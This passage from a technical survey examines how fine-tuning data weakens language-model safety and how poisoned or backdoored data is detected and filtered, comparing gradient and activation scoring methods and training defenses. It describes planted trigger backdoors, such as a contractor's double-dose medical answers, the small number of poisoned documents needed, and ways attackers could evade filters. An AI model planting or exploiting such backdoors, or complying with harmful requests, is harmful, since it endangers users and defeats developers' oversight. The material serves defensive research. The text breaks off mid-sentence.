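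Each of these pretraining runs took about 20,000 GPU-hours, so testing individual documents in this way is out of the question.

### When a high score indicates a cause

Suppose an influence method gives high scores to 300 of the medical assistant's answers. The developer could retrain without them to learn whether the misalignment depends on them, or train on them alone to learn whether they are enough to produce it. With the career advice, training on a small, highly ranked set was enough to misalign the model, but removing a larger one left most of the misalignment because the remaining examples could also cause it. So if removing the 300 answers changes little, the scores may still be right, and the developer may need to remove many more.

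If the scores measure the effect on a concept direction, the developer also needs to check behaviour, because a document can cause the internal change a monitor detects without causing the behaviour the developer wants to prevent. Vetter and colleagues trained models on the unedited web documents that most strongly activated each feature. This increased the feature's activation in 21 of 23 cases, but training on human-written documents did not reliably make the models misaligned.

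## Harmless-looking data that weakens safety training

A model can lose some of its safety training even when every answer it trains on is sound, whereas emergent misalignment begins with bad answers. If the medical assistant's developer deleted all 1,000 dangerous answers and trained on the other 9,000, the assistant could still become more willing to help with harmful requests, as Kaplan's models did after training on correct medical advice. A content filter is poorly suited to this problem because it screens text for harmful content, and here only the text's effect on the model is harmful.

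### A hundred harmless examples

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, searched for examples that weaken safety training in Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of ordinary instructions and answers. After removing entries with explicitly harmful content, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 examples at a time and sent it 520 harmful requests. The attack success rate is the share of requests whose answers received the worst score on a judge model's five-point scale. It was 0% before fine-tuning.

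| 100 examples used for training | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| Activations most similar to harmful examples | 71.0% | 31.8% |
| Highest two-sided gradient score | 66.5% | 53.3% |
| Lowest two-sided gradient score | 3.8% | 17.5% |

Training on 100 openly harmful examples gave 65.8%, so the harmless examples chosen from Alpaca did about as much damage.

The gradient score applies TracIn's approximation to the first training step. Let g(z) be the gradient for training example z, scaled to length 1. The researchers computed it on only the first ten tokens of the answer, where a model usually either refuses or begins to comply. They also took ten harmful requests and paired each one with a harmful answer and with a safe answer, such as a refusal. If g_harm and g_safe are the average gradients of the two sets, the score is

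g(z) · g_harm − g(z) · g_safe.

Suppose g_harm is (0.6, 0.8) and g_safe is (−0.6, 0.8). The second number reflects what harmful answers and refusals share, such as their topic. A training answer with gradient (0, 1) has a dot product of 0.8 with g_harm, and one with gradient (1, 0) has 0.6, so a score using only g_harm would rank the first as more dangerous. Subtracting each answer's dot product with g_safe gives two-sided scores of 0 and 1.2, which reverses the order. He et al. found that this subtraction was essential in their experiments. When they used only g_harm to score Dolly, training on the 100 highest-scoring examples gave an attack success rate of 4.9%, while training on the 100 lowest-scoring gave 47.9%.

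Many of the selected examples were lists or mathematics. Training on 100 random list examples from Alpaca gave a rate of 39.4%, and training on 100 random mathematics examples gave 56.3%. Rewriting only the answers in 100 random examples as lists raised the rate from 13.0% to 55.5%. The content stayed much the same, so this is good evidence that format itself can weaken safety. One possible reason is that refusals tend to start with words like "I'm sorry", and training on answers that start with "1." makes the model less likely to start with those words.

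### How content filters do

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *DataShield* that after harmless fine-tuning, Llama 3's activations still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones but had moved along a compliance direction. The researchers computed this direction by subtracting activations on refusals from activations on harmful answers. The fine-tuned model seems to recognise harmful requests about as well as before but comply anyway. Any example that rewards quick, direct help could contribute to this. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) reports that safety weakens more when the fine-tuning data resembles the data originally used for safety training.

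Zhang, Zhou and colleagues also tested a content filter, Llama Guard, by training Llama 3 on the 1,000 examples the filter rated most likely to be unsafe. On Alpaca, this gave an attack success rate of 25.0% on one benchmark, slightly above the 18.5% for random examples and well below the 51.5% for examples chosen by compliance direction. On Dolly, Llama Guard's riskiest examples gave 84.5%, close to the compliance method's 86.5%. But the 1,000 Dolly examples that Llama Guard rated safest still gave 54.5%, compared with 0% for the compliance method's safest 1,000. Llama Guard could find some damaging data in Dolly, but training on examples it rated safe could still weaken the model's safety.

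### Drift first, collapse later

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* studies the same problem in the model's parameters. The researchers fine-tuned a model on 3,000 unsafe examples and took the change in its parameters as the danger direction, V_danger. They obtained a safety direction, V_safety, the same way, by training the original model with DPO to prefer safe answers. Moving a model's parameters along the danger direction made all three tested models' answers less safe. Moving them along the safety direction made two models safer but did not consistently improve the third, Llama 2, which was already very safe.

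If θ₀ is the original model and θₜ is the model after t steps, the drift along a direction V is

p(t) = (θₜ − θ₀) · V / ‖V‖.

The researchers tracked this quantity while fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on 5,000 Dolly examples. Early in training, drift along the danger direction rose quickly from 0 to about 6, while a reward model's safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. Drift then slowed, and the safety score fell below 1. Drift along the safety direction stayed near zero throughout, so the model did not simply move back along the path of its safety training.

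Two such phases would suit a monitor, because drift would give a warning while the model was still mostly safe. The pattern appeared in Qwen and Llama 2 on both Dolly and Alpaca, but Llama 3.1 lost safety more evenly when trained on Alpaca. Drift along the danger direction rose and safety declined in all six combinations of model and dataset, so the experiment gives no false positive rate and doesn't show whether a run that stayed safe would drift less. Some of the drift may be generic, since the danger direction and the harmless runs both come from supervised fine-tuning on answered questions. A direction built from known-safe answers would have been a useful control.

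### Scoring each example by its update

The same paper introduces SQSD (Sample-Level Quantification of Safety Degradation), which scores an example by the direction one training step on it would move the parameters. The calculation has three steps.

1. Compute the update. Under LoRA, one step on example z changes A by −η∇_A L(z) and B by −η∇_B L(z). To first order, the product BA therefore changes by ΔW = −η(B∇_A L + ∇_B L A).
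2. For each weight matrix m, scale the update to length 1, giving uₘ, and compute the projection gap uₘ · dₘ − uₘ · sₘ. Here dₘ and sₘ are the danger and safety directions for that matrix, also scaled to length 1.
3. Add up the gaps for all the matrices.

A high score means that training on the example would move the model more towards the unsafe version than towards the safe one.

Without the scaling in the second step, short answers get inflated scores. The first token of an answer is hard to predict because there are many ways to begin, and the end marker of a very short answer is also unexpected. A short answer has few other tokens to average with these two high losses, so its average loss and gradient are larger. In Dolly, answers of 4 to 9 tokens had losses of 2 to 12, while longer ones mostly had losses of 1 to 4.

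Suppose the danger direction is (1, 0) and the safety direction is (0, 1). A one-word answer produces the update (3, 2), and a long list produces (0.8, 0.2). The raw gaps between the danger and safety components are 1 and 0.6, so the one-word answer looks riskier. Dividing each gap by the length of its update vector gives 0.28 and 0.73, which makes the list look riskier.

To test the scores, the researchers took five groups of 1,000 Dolly examples from the top to the bottom of the ranking and trained Qwen3-8B on each. Attack success was 71.3% for the top group and fell to 29.5%, 10.2%, 7.3% and 2.6% for the others. Without scaling, the figures were 13.1%, 31.6%, 41.3%, 16.9% and 0.6%, so the middle group did the most damage. Scores from Qwen3-8B also correctly ordered the five groups for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, although attack success for the top group was only 28.9%.

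Attack success fell from each group to the next in 10 of the 12 combinations of model, dataset and danger direction. That figure is probably too favourable. SQSD works well only when the developer computes updates at parameters where safety is sensitive to small changes. The researchers sometimes replaced the most sensitive starting checkpoint when its scores did not predict safety consistently, and in 3 of the 12 cases they used one ranked third or fourth for sensitivity. A developer screening new data would not have the results needed to make that choice.

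### Activations instead of gradients

*Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces LARF, a method that doesn't use gradients. LARF first looks for the layer that most affects refusals. It strengthens or weakens each layer's weights by 10 or 20% and counts how often the model refuses 110 harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as ones about killing time. In Llama 3, the 13th layer had the largest effect.

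LARF then compares the activation at the end of each training example, r, with two averages from that layer. One comes from harmful answers and the other from refusals of the same requests. The score is

cos(r, r_unsafe) − cos(r, r_safe).

This score has the same two-sided form as He and colleagues' gradient score but needs no backward pass. Scoring Alpaca took half an hour on one A100 GPU, while the gradient method took three hours on four A100s, about 24 times as much GPU time.

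*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* compared these methods and a reward model that rates the safety of the text itself, using Dolly. Each cell gives attack success after training on the highest-ranked group, followed by attack success after training on the lowest-ranked group.

| Ranking method | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sided gradient score | 3.5%, 15.6% | 56.6%, 16.9% | 22.4%, 11.8% |
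| LARF | 84.2%, 1.1% | 61.3%, 11.1% | 1.3%, 1.6% |
| Reward model | 59.8%, 5.5% | 67.6%, 20.2% | 44.4%, 0.0% |
| SQSD | 71.3%, 2.6% | 79.8%, 4.7% | 45.3%, 0.4% |

The gradient score ranked the two groups backwards for Qwen, and LARF could not separate them for Llama 2. The reward model, which judges only content, was more consistent than either. A graded safety rating of content can therefore be informative even when no example is harmful enough for a filter to reject. However, the reward model was much less reliable in the middle of the ranking, and its scores put all five groups in the right order in only one of six cases.

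Separating the riskiest examples from the safest is also easier than making a realistic dataset safer. Li, Li and colleagues removed the 2,000 riskiest of 10,000 examples from datasets for coding, medical questions and mathematics. This lowered attack success by 0 to 6 percentage points compared with removing 2,000 at random. On the medical questions, the closest match to the medical assistant's data, the reduction was under 1 point for both Llama models and about 5 points for Qwen.

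LARF's highest-ranked examples tend to be long answers written as separate points. In Alpaca, they averaged 333 to 354 tokens, depending on the model, compared with 138 for the whole dataset. Ranking by unscaled gradients favours short answers instead, so the examples any one method selects may not be a reliable description of dangerous data.

### SimpleLoRIF and SafeTulu

Reddy and colleagues applied gradient scoring to a much larger dataset, Tulu 3, which has 939,343 fine-tuning examples. Their method, SimpleLoRIF, works as follows.

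1. Run each example through a small reference model, Qwen3 0.6B, and compute gradients only in its last four transformer blocks (the repeated units that make up the network).
2. Compress the gradients as LoRIF does.
3. Do the same for 43,469 unsafe answers from a safety dataset called SafeRLHF, and group them into clusters.
4. Score each training example by the similarity between its gradient and that of the nearest cluster.
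5. Remove the 20% of examples with the highest scores.

The researchers chose four blocks by testing how well gradients predicted which mathematics questions a model would start getting right after training. Two blocks gave an AUC of 0.65, four gave 0.684, and six or eight improved it little further. With this shortcut, embedding all of Tulu 3 took 61 minutes on eight H100 GPUs.

They call the remaining 80% SafeTulu. To test it, they fine-tuned four models and attacked them with GCG, which searches for a string of tokens that, when added to a harmful request, makes the model comply. These are the attack success rates, averaged over three training runs.

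| Training data | Qwen3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Olmo 2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tulu 3 | 47.7% | 38.0% | 48.3% | 11.7% |
| Random 20% removed | 52.0% | 40.0% | 48.0% | 9.7% |
| 20% removed by a content judge | 47.3% | 39.0% | 46.3% | 8.7% |
| 20% removed by the two-sided gradient score | 46.3% | 35.3% | 49.0% | 9.3% |
| SafeTulu | 37.0% | 30.3% | 41.3% | 7.0% |

The reported reduction of "up to 22%" is the relative reduction for Qwen, where attack success fell by 10.7 percentage points, from 47.7% to 37.0%. It fell by 7.7 points for the small Llama model, 7.0 for Olmo and 4.7 for the larger Llama model. SafeTulu also did best against ActorBreaker, an attack that leads up to a harmful request over several turns, but the improvement was only 3 to 7 points.

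The models mostly performed about as well on knowledge, coding, mathematics and medical questions as models trained on all the data. They also refused harmless requests about as often, so they did not become safer simply by refusing more.

SimpleLoRIF scores examples only by their similarity to unsafe answers. This one-sided approach failed for He and colleagues, but here it beat the two-sided score. SimpleLoRIF also uses the whole answer instead of the first ten tokens, and compares examples with clusters of unsafe answers instead of a single average, so this result does not isolate the effect of leaving out the safe answers. A two-sided version of SimpleLoRIF would be an obvious next test.

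### Scores before and after a model goes wrong

Reddy and colleagues tested insecure against secure code using models that were already misaligned. They collected these models' harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, and scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples by similarity to those answers. They then repeated the scoring with the models from before insecure-code training.

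| Model used to compute gradients | AUC before insecure-code training | AUC after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.431 | 0.865 |

After training, Mistral's result is strong, but Qwen's score of 0.604 would be a poor basis for removing individual examples. Before training, Qwen's score was slightly better than chance and Mistral's slightly favoured the secure code. Gradients could therefore help explain emergent misalignment after it has happened, but these scores would not have flagged the data before training.

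The signal also depends on which model's harmful answers serve as the target. When the researchers gave the misaligned Qwen model Mistral's harmful answers, the AUC fell to 0.247, meaning secure code usually scored higher than insecure code. SafeTulu partly avoids both problems, since its scores came from one small model that was not misaligned, and those scores still helped models from other families. The researchers suggest that general safety degradation is a more direct effect than emergent misalignment, and so is easier to trace across models.

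### What the filter removed

The content judge removed 15.4 to 15.6% of each of three mathematics subsets. SimpleLoRIF removed 7.9% of one and 19.4% of another, so it responds to something other than subject matter. In the first subset, examples with a Python error message were 1.71 times as likely to be removed as the average example. In other subsets, SimpleLoRIF tended to remove simple requests for a Python function and word problems solved by a series of arithmetic steps, and to keep problems that set up and solve equations.

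Reddy and colleagues suggest that direct answers may reinforce a habit of immediate compliance, but they stress that these patterns are correlations. Nobody has yet removed only the examples with error messages and retrained. Answer length does not explain the selection, since the removed examples were clearly shorter in only 6 of the 11 largest subsets.

The filter also removed 39.4% and 41.0% of two subsets meant to teach safe behaviour, including a plain refusal of a request to share illegal pornography. The one-sided score may be responsible, because a refusal and a harmful answer to similar requests share a topic, and the score does not subtract what they share.

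### What removing a fifth says about precision

A fifth of Tulu 3 is about 188,000 examples, and no labels show how many of them weaken safety. The closest evidence is an experiment in which Reddy and colleagues removed different shares of the data before training the small Llama model.

| Share removed | Attack success, gradient filter | Attack success, content judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.0% | 38.0% |
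| 5% | 35.0% | 36.3% |
| 10% | 33.7% | 35.0% |
| 20% | 30.3% | 39.0% |
| 40% | 39.0% | 43.0% |

The gradient filter kept helping for longer than the judge, which suggests that it found more of the damaging data. But removing the second fifth of the ranking cancelled all the benefit of removing the first, so many examples in the second fifth were probably protecting the model. The 20% cut-off therefore did not leave room for error. A developer would have to retrain to find the right share to remove from each dataset, and the uncertainty of about 1.5 points in most of these figures makes small differences hard to detect.

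The first fifth could also contain mostly harmless examples and still produce this result. If 5% of Tulu 3 were damaging and the filter caught all of it, three-quarters of what it removed would be false positives. Losing them would do little harm to the models' abilities, because removing a random fifth barely affected those either. The medical assistant's developer has less data to spare, and removing 2,000 of 10,000 answers could eliminate most of the advice on children's doses if that advice happens to be written as numbered lists.

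Removing a large share of the riskiest examples still leaves much of the damage in place. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on 10,000 Dolly examples, which raised attack success on one benchmark from 11.0% to 80.5%. When they removed the riskiest fifth, attack success was 71.5% if they chose the examples with the two-sided gradient score, 50.3% with LARF and 47.0% with their own compliance score. They attribute the rise in compliance to the combined effect of all the training examples, with some contributing more than others. If they are right, no clear line separates safe examples from damaging ones, and a filter's precision depends on how large an effect the developer counts as harmful.

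## Detecting deliberately poisoned data

In a poisoned dataset, safe examples are clearly distinct from damaging ones, because someone planted the damaging ones on purpose. A backdoor is a kind of poisoning that makes a model misbehave only when a trigger, such as a particular phrase, appears in the prompt. Suppose a contractor who writes training answers for the medical assistant adds 250 that double the correct dose, all in response to questions containing a certain phrase. The assistant then doubles the dose when a question contains that phrase and gives sound advice otherwise.

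The planted answers all teach one behaviour, so a method that detects one of them has a good chance of detecting the others, whereas accidental damage is often spread across thousands of examples with little in common. But the contractor chose the planted answers to escape notice, and can change them after learning how the developer screens data.

### How few documents are enough

Earlier research assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the training data, which for a large model would mean an enormous amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250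 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens. If the clean documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, the dataset would hold about 155 million documents. A developer who inspected a random 100,000 of them would have about an 85% chance of finding no poisoned documents. A rule that accepted any dataset with less than 0.1% bad documents would allow up to about 155,000 of them, roughly 600 times as many as the attacker needed.

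A filter therefore has to limit the number of poisoned documents that remain, whatever share of the data they make up. For this backdoor, catching 150 of 250 poisoned documents would leave 100, which was too few to work. If the attacker planted 2,000, the filter would have to catch 95% of them to leave 100.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, and raised the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The number of poisoned examples still largely determined whether the backdoor worked. Diluting doubtful data with a lot of clean data therefore gives little protection.

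The result may not hold for every behaviour, or survive later training. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors persist through realistic post-training, and in a smaller experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) studied a more complicated behaviour through SFT, DPO and RL. When 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned, the trigger worked on 20% of prompts after this training, where a prompt counted if any of 32 attempts succeeded. At 0.01% and below, it worked on at most 1.4%. Each result comes from a single run.

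Larger models may also lose more of the poison's effect in post-training. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) used planted public comments to make models favour one named entity over another. The effect after pretraining was similar at all model sizes, but after SFT a 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of it, while a 1.3-billion-parameter model kept less than 15%. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) adds that a model's sensitivity to poisoned text changes during pretraining. The figure of 250 is best read as evidence that very small amounts can suffice, not as a safe limit for other attacks.

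### Tracing a bad output with RepT

After a developer sees the medical assistant recommend a double dose, they need to find the training answers that caused this recommendation. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* introduced representation gradient tracing (RepT) for this purpose. RepT compares activations and the gradients of the loss with respect to those activations, instead of parameter gradients.

1. Choose a layer. On a small set of prompts, measure how similar each layer's activations are to those of the layer before, and take the layer where the similarity is lowest. If no layer stands out, use the last one.
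2. For every training example and for the bad output, record the activation at the last token of the prompt, which summarises the question. Also record the gradient at the first token of the answer, which describes how the activation would have to change to make the answer more likely.
3. Join the two vectors end to end into a signature, h(z).
4. Score each training example by cos(h(z), h(bad output)).

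Suppose each half of the signature has two numbers, with the activation half first, and the bad output's signature is (1, 0, 0, 1). Training answer A is a sound response to the same question and has the signature (1, 0, 0, −1). Training answer B gives a dangerous dose in reply to a slightly different question and has the signature (0.8, 0.6, 0, 1). A scores 1 and B scores 0.8 on the activation half alone, but A scores 0 and B scores 0.9 when both halves are used.

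The researchers tested RepT on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on 4,750 clean examples and 250 harmful ones. In a separate backdoor test, they altered 250 of 5,000 ordinary examples by adding a trigger to the prompt and changing the sentiment of the answer. The table shows the percentage of each method's top 250 examples that were planted. Random choice would give 5%.

| Method | Harmful examples | Backdoor examples |
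|---|---|---|
| RepT | 96.6–99.2% | 99.7–99.9% |
| LESS | 24.0–29.2% | 4.9–7.7% |
| TracIn with layer normalisation | 18.8–24.2% | 4.9–6.8% |
| Influence function | 10.0–23.1% | 4.2–5.8% |

Because each dataset contained 250 planted examples, these figures are also the shares of planted examples found. On the backdoor data, the parameter-gradient methods did no better than chance, or barely better. RepT also needs less computation. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained with LoRA, RepT took 22 minutes to score the data, while the influence function took about 20 hours. For a 70-billion-parameter model, RepT took five hours, and 98.5% of its top 100 examples were harmful.

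RepT can also identify the words in the training data responsible for a bad output. It adds up the normalised gradients from all the tokens of the bad output and compares the sum with the gradient at each token of a training example. In one test, 100 of 1,000 training examples confused silver with sodium, and the model learned to give silver's symbol as "Na". The highest-scoring token in those examples was "Na".

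The near-perfect scores partly reflect the design of the tests. In the backdoor test, the test prompt contained the same trigger as all 250 planted examples, so their activations shared an obvious feature. A developer who had guessed the trigger could have found the planted examples with a text search. In the other test, the harmful training examples and the test prompts came from one collection and the clean examples from another. The researchers also checked the ranking against the examples' labels and did not retrain the model without the flagged examples.

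RepT's use of the answer's first token could be a weakness for the medical assistant. If the method uses the last layer, the gradient at that token depends only on how the answer begins. Safe and dangerous answers may both begin "The usual dose is", and the signature would then contain little information about the number that follows.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), three of whom also worked on RepT, argue in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* that methods often disagree because they measure different things, not only because they approximate badly. In a simple image classifier where they could calculate influence exactly, changing the target from the loss on an image to the score for its class produced a significantly different ranking. In language models, they found that default scores based on loss or similarity can obscure the responsible examples, which a target closer to the behaviour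 can reveal. For the contractor's backdoor, a natural target would be the difference between the assistant's answers with and without the phrase.

### When the trigger never comes up

RepT starts from an observed bad output, so it can only diagnose a backdoor after someone has triggered it. Ordinary testing is unlikely to trigger one. Souly and colleagues' fine-tuned models still refused harmful requests that had no trigger, and even those with a similar-looking trigger.

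*PoisonForge* (2026) studied poison that affects only certain tasks. Ten poisoned examples, 1% of the training set, produced the planted behaviour in 38.8% of the targeted cases on average across 12 models. On other tasks it appeared only 0.47% of the time. Scores on three standard benchmarks stayed within one percentage point of the original models', so a developer who didn't test the targeted tasks would probably miss the poisoning.

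A monitor that reads activations could have the same blind spot. Nghiem and colleagues did not test their monitor on deliberately poisoned data, and their 115 neutral prompts would not include a trigger phrase known only to the contractor. A backdoor might still affect activations on prompts without the trigger, but the model's normal behaviour on those prompts gives no reason to rely on that.

### Scoring each example's gradient with GradSentry

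Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, try to find poisoned examples before training, without a known trigger or an observed failure. Their method measures whether a few simple patterns dominate each example's gradient or many contribute. The gradient is a matrix, and any matrix can be written as a sum of such patterns, whose strengths are its singular values σ₁, σ₂, ….

1. Compute the gradient for the model's final weight matrix, which converts activations into a score for every possible next token. To save time, keep only an eighth of the rows and an eighth of the columns.
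2. Find the k = 16 largest singular values and divide each by their total, so that pⱼ = σⱼ / Σσ.
3. Calculate the normalised spectral entropy,

   H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ / log k,

   which is 0 when a single pattern accounts for the whole gradient and 1 when all k are equally strong.
4. Plot the distribution of scores. If it has two peaks, put the threshold at the lowest point between them. Otherwise, use 0.7. Remove every example above the threshold.

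With k = 4 for simplicity, suppose a clean answer's gradient has singular values 90, 5, 3 and 2. Their shares of the total are 0.90, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, and H is 0.31. A poisoned answer whose gradient has singular values 40, 30, 20 and 10 has an H of 0.92, so a threshold of 0.7 would separate the two. Doubling a gradient would not change H, because H depends only on the shares.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to what the model learns from each kind of example. A clean example mostly reinforces patterns the model already has, while a poisoned one requires it to link the trigger to a new output and still perform the normal task. They tested the method on Llama-2-7B with four question-answering datasets and four kinds of trigger, poisoning 10% of each dataset. The precision figures here are derived from their reported F1 scores, which combine precision with the share of poisoned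 examples found.

| Dataset | Poison missed | Precision | Flagged when all data is clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 0% | 54–58% | 10.6% |
| FreebaseQA | 0% | 99.6–99.8% | 0.06% |
| CoQA | 0% | 99.2–99.4% | 0.06% |
| Natural Questions | 0% | 95% | 0.6% |

After filtering and retraining, the backdoor never worked in any of the 16 combinations, and accuracy on the normal task stayed about the same. GradSentry also found all the poison when it made up anywhere from 1% to 90% of the data. Checking each example took 20 to 50 milliseconds, so checking the medical assistant's 10,000 answers would take about three to eight minutes.

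The average understates how much the errors on WebQA would matter in practice. Nearly half of the flagged examples were clean, and a developer with no poison in the dataset would still lose a tenth of it. GraCeFul, an earlier method that groups similar gradients and treats one group as poisoned, did worse, discarding almost half of the examples when the WebQA data was entirely clean.

GraCeFul's results also suggest that a filter need not catch every planted example. On poisoned WebQA it missed about 11% of them, or nearly 40, yet the backdoor no longer worked after retraining. This agrees with Souly and colleagues' finding that an attack needs some minimum number of poisoned examples, though that number will differ between attacks.

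A simpler explanation for GradSentry's success is answer length. Each answer token adds one rank-one term to the gradient of the final matrix, so the gradient can't have more non-zero singular values than the answer has tokens. A six-token answer can therefore score at most log 6 / log 16 ≈ 0.65, which is below the default threshold, regardless of its content. Answers in these datasets are often only a few words long, but every poisoned answer in the tests ended with the same long invitation to click a malicious link, so the entropy score may partly detect the extra length. A control in which some clean answers end with an equally long harmless sentence would help test this explanation.

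The medical assistant's answers are whole paragraphs, so many clean ones could have high entropy. The contractor's answers differ from sound ones only in a number. GradSentry's results therefore give little evidence of how well it would work on this data.

### An attacker who knows the method

Zhao and colleagues tested an attacker who knows how GradSentry works and dilutes the poisoned examples with ordinary material. The method still found every poisoned example on all four datasets, but these examples kept the same malicious ending. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker could instead search for poisoned text that directly minimises the entropy score while keeping the backdoor effective. They describe this as much harder and did not test it, so they claim robustness only to the dilution they tried.

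An, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* that filters evaluating each example as a whole detect harmful supervision substantially less often when it is mixed into otherwise benign samples.

An attacker might also keep the intended behaviour out of the data. Souly and colleagues describe work by Bouaziz and others (2025), who used gradients to construct pretraining text that taught a model specific responses to specific prompts without containing those responses. Searching such a dataset for the behaviour would not reveal it.

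Gradients might still connect data and behaviour that share no words. The closest evidence is Reddy and colleagues' mixed results on insecure code. Nobody designed that code to defeat a gradient method, so deliberately disguised data would probably be harder to trace.

### Reducing the effect of suspicious examples during training

Instead of deciding which examples to delete, a developer can change how much the model learns from them. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, do this with a weight for every example in a batch. For a prompt x and training answer y, they compare the probability the model gives to y with the probability it gives to a standard refusal, y_ref:

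r = log [π(y | x) / π(y_ref | x)].

Each example's weight is exp(r/τ) divided by the sum of exp(r/τ) over the batch, where τ controls how sharply the weights differ. If r/τ is 2 for two harmless examples and −1 for a harmful one, the weights are 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 instead of a third each. The model recalculates the weights at each step, so the method depends on the model continuing to prefer refusals to harmful answers.

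To preserve that preference, Antibody also changes the safety training before fine-tuning. It steers the model towards parameters where a small training step on harmful data barely lowers the loss on that data. It also trains the model to keep refusing after a simulated step on harmful data.

Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on four tasks with 20% harmful data, then measured how often it gave harmful answers to malicious prompts. The Antibody defense reduced the average rate from 33.6% with ordinary training to 7.0%, and slightly improved task performance. With Antibody, the rate was 1.2 to 1.5% after fine-tuning on three of the tasks, but 24.2% after fine-tuning on general instructions.

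| Training method | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 23.9% |
| With flatter harmful loss | 13.0% |
| With example weights added | 4.4% |
| With refusal training added | 1.2% |

Antibody's weights on training examples help separate harmful answers from good ones when the model would refuse the prompt. The medical assistant is very unlikely to refuse a parent's question about paracetamol, so an answer with the wrong dose can receive as much weight as a correct one. Antibody is therefore better suited to preventing a model from learning to answer dangerous requests than to preventing it from learning harmful answers to ordinary questions.

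Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, modify the gradient of the whole batch instead. At each step they compute the gradient on the user's data, g_user, and another on a small set of trusted safety examples, g_align. If the dot product of the two is negative, a step that helps the user's task would damage safety. They then remove the conflicting part:

g′ = g_user − (g_user · g_align / ‖g_align‖²) g_align.

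For example, let g_user = (−3, 1) and g_align = (1, 1). Their dot product is −2 and ‖g_align‖² is 2, so g′ = (−3, 1) + (1, 1) = (−2, 2), which has a dot product of zero with g_align. The update adds a multiple of g_align to g′, so it also actively maintains safety. The researchers compute g_align from a loss that keeps the model's predictions on the trusted prompts close to the original model's.

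The conflict grows with the amount of harmful data. The cosine between the two gradients was 0.02 on clean data, −0.05 when a quarter of the data was harmful and −0.16 when all of it was. Across datasets with 5 to 25% harmful examples, SafeGrad reduced harmful answers from Gemma 3 4B from an average of 49.4% to 4.0%, while task accuracy fell from 94.3% to 93.7%. Ten trusted examples gave nearly the same protection as 100. The method used about 3.8 times as much GPU memory-time (memory multiplied by hours) as ordinary fine-tuning. A version with a simpler safety loss used about twice as much as ordinary fine-tuning, but at 20% harmful data, 11.7% of its answers were harmful, compared with 4.4% for the full method.

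SafeGrad works on the combined gradient of a batch, so it does not identify individual examples. It also protects only what the trusted examples cover. If they include requests for weapons and malware but no questions about children's medicines, the contractor's wrong doses may not conflict with the trusted examples. Backdoors are also difficult, because a model can learn to misbehave when it sees the trigger while still behaving correctly on every trusted example that lacks it. Yi and colleagues tested openly harmful examples but not ones with triggers.

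An and colleagues work at the finer scale of individual tokens, comparing a safe reference model with one they deliberately fine-tuned on harmful data. If the harmful reference gives a training token a much higher probability than the safe one does, their method nearly cancels the update from that token. The model being trained can then learn from the useful parts of an answer while learning little from the harmful part. For the medical assistant, the two reference models would need to assign very different probabilities to the dose itself, so someone would first need a model that reliably gives the correct dose.

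## False alarms and missed examples

Most of these methods produce either a list of suspicious examples or an alarm at some checkpoint, and both are sometimes wrong. How much the mistakes matter depends mainly on how rare harmful data is and how the developer responds to the list or alarm.

### Precision when harmful data is rare

Suppose a detector flags 90% of harmful examples (its recall) and 2% of harmless ones (its false positive rate). In a dataset of one million examples, 0.1% of them harmful, it flags 900 of the 1,000 harmful examples and 19,980 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Only about 4% of the flagged examples are harmful. That percentage would be higher in a dataset with a larger share of harmful examples.

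| Share harmful | Harmful, flagged | Harmless, flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450,000 | 10,000 | 98% |
| 10% | 90,000 | 18,000 | 83% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 19,800 | 31% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 19,980 | 4% |

If a share π of the data is harmful, and the detector has recall R and false positive rate F,

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

A flag multiplies the odds that an example is harmful by R/F, which is 45 here. Even odds become 45 to 1, but odds of 1 to 999 only become about 1 to 22.

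Many test datasets contain equal numbers of target and non-target examples, including the four mixed datasets that Kowal and colleagues filtered and the code examples that Reddy and colleagues compared. Precision on such data is a poor guide to precision on a real training set. In OpenAssistant, where 2 to 3% of the data is toxic, this detector's precision would be 48 to 58%.

The 4% is also an average over all flagged examples, and those just above the threshold are much less likely to be harmful. If harmful and harmless scores both follow normal distributions with the same variance, an example exactly at this detector's threshold has a 0.36% chance of being harmful. That figure, not the average, is the relevant one for a developer deciding whether to lower the threshold.

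### From AUROC to a threshold

The same assumption about scores turns an AUROC into error rates. If the harmful scores average d standard deviations above the harmless ones, then AUROC = Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. To reach recall R, the developer must accept a false positive rate of

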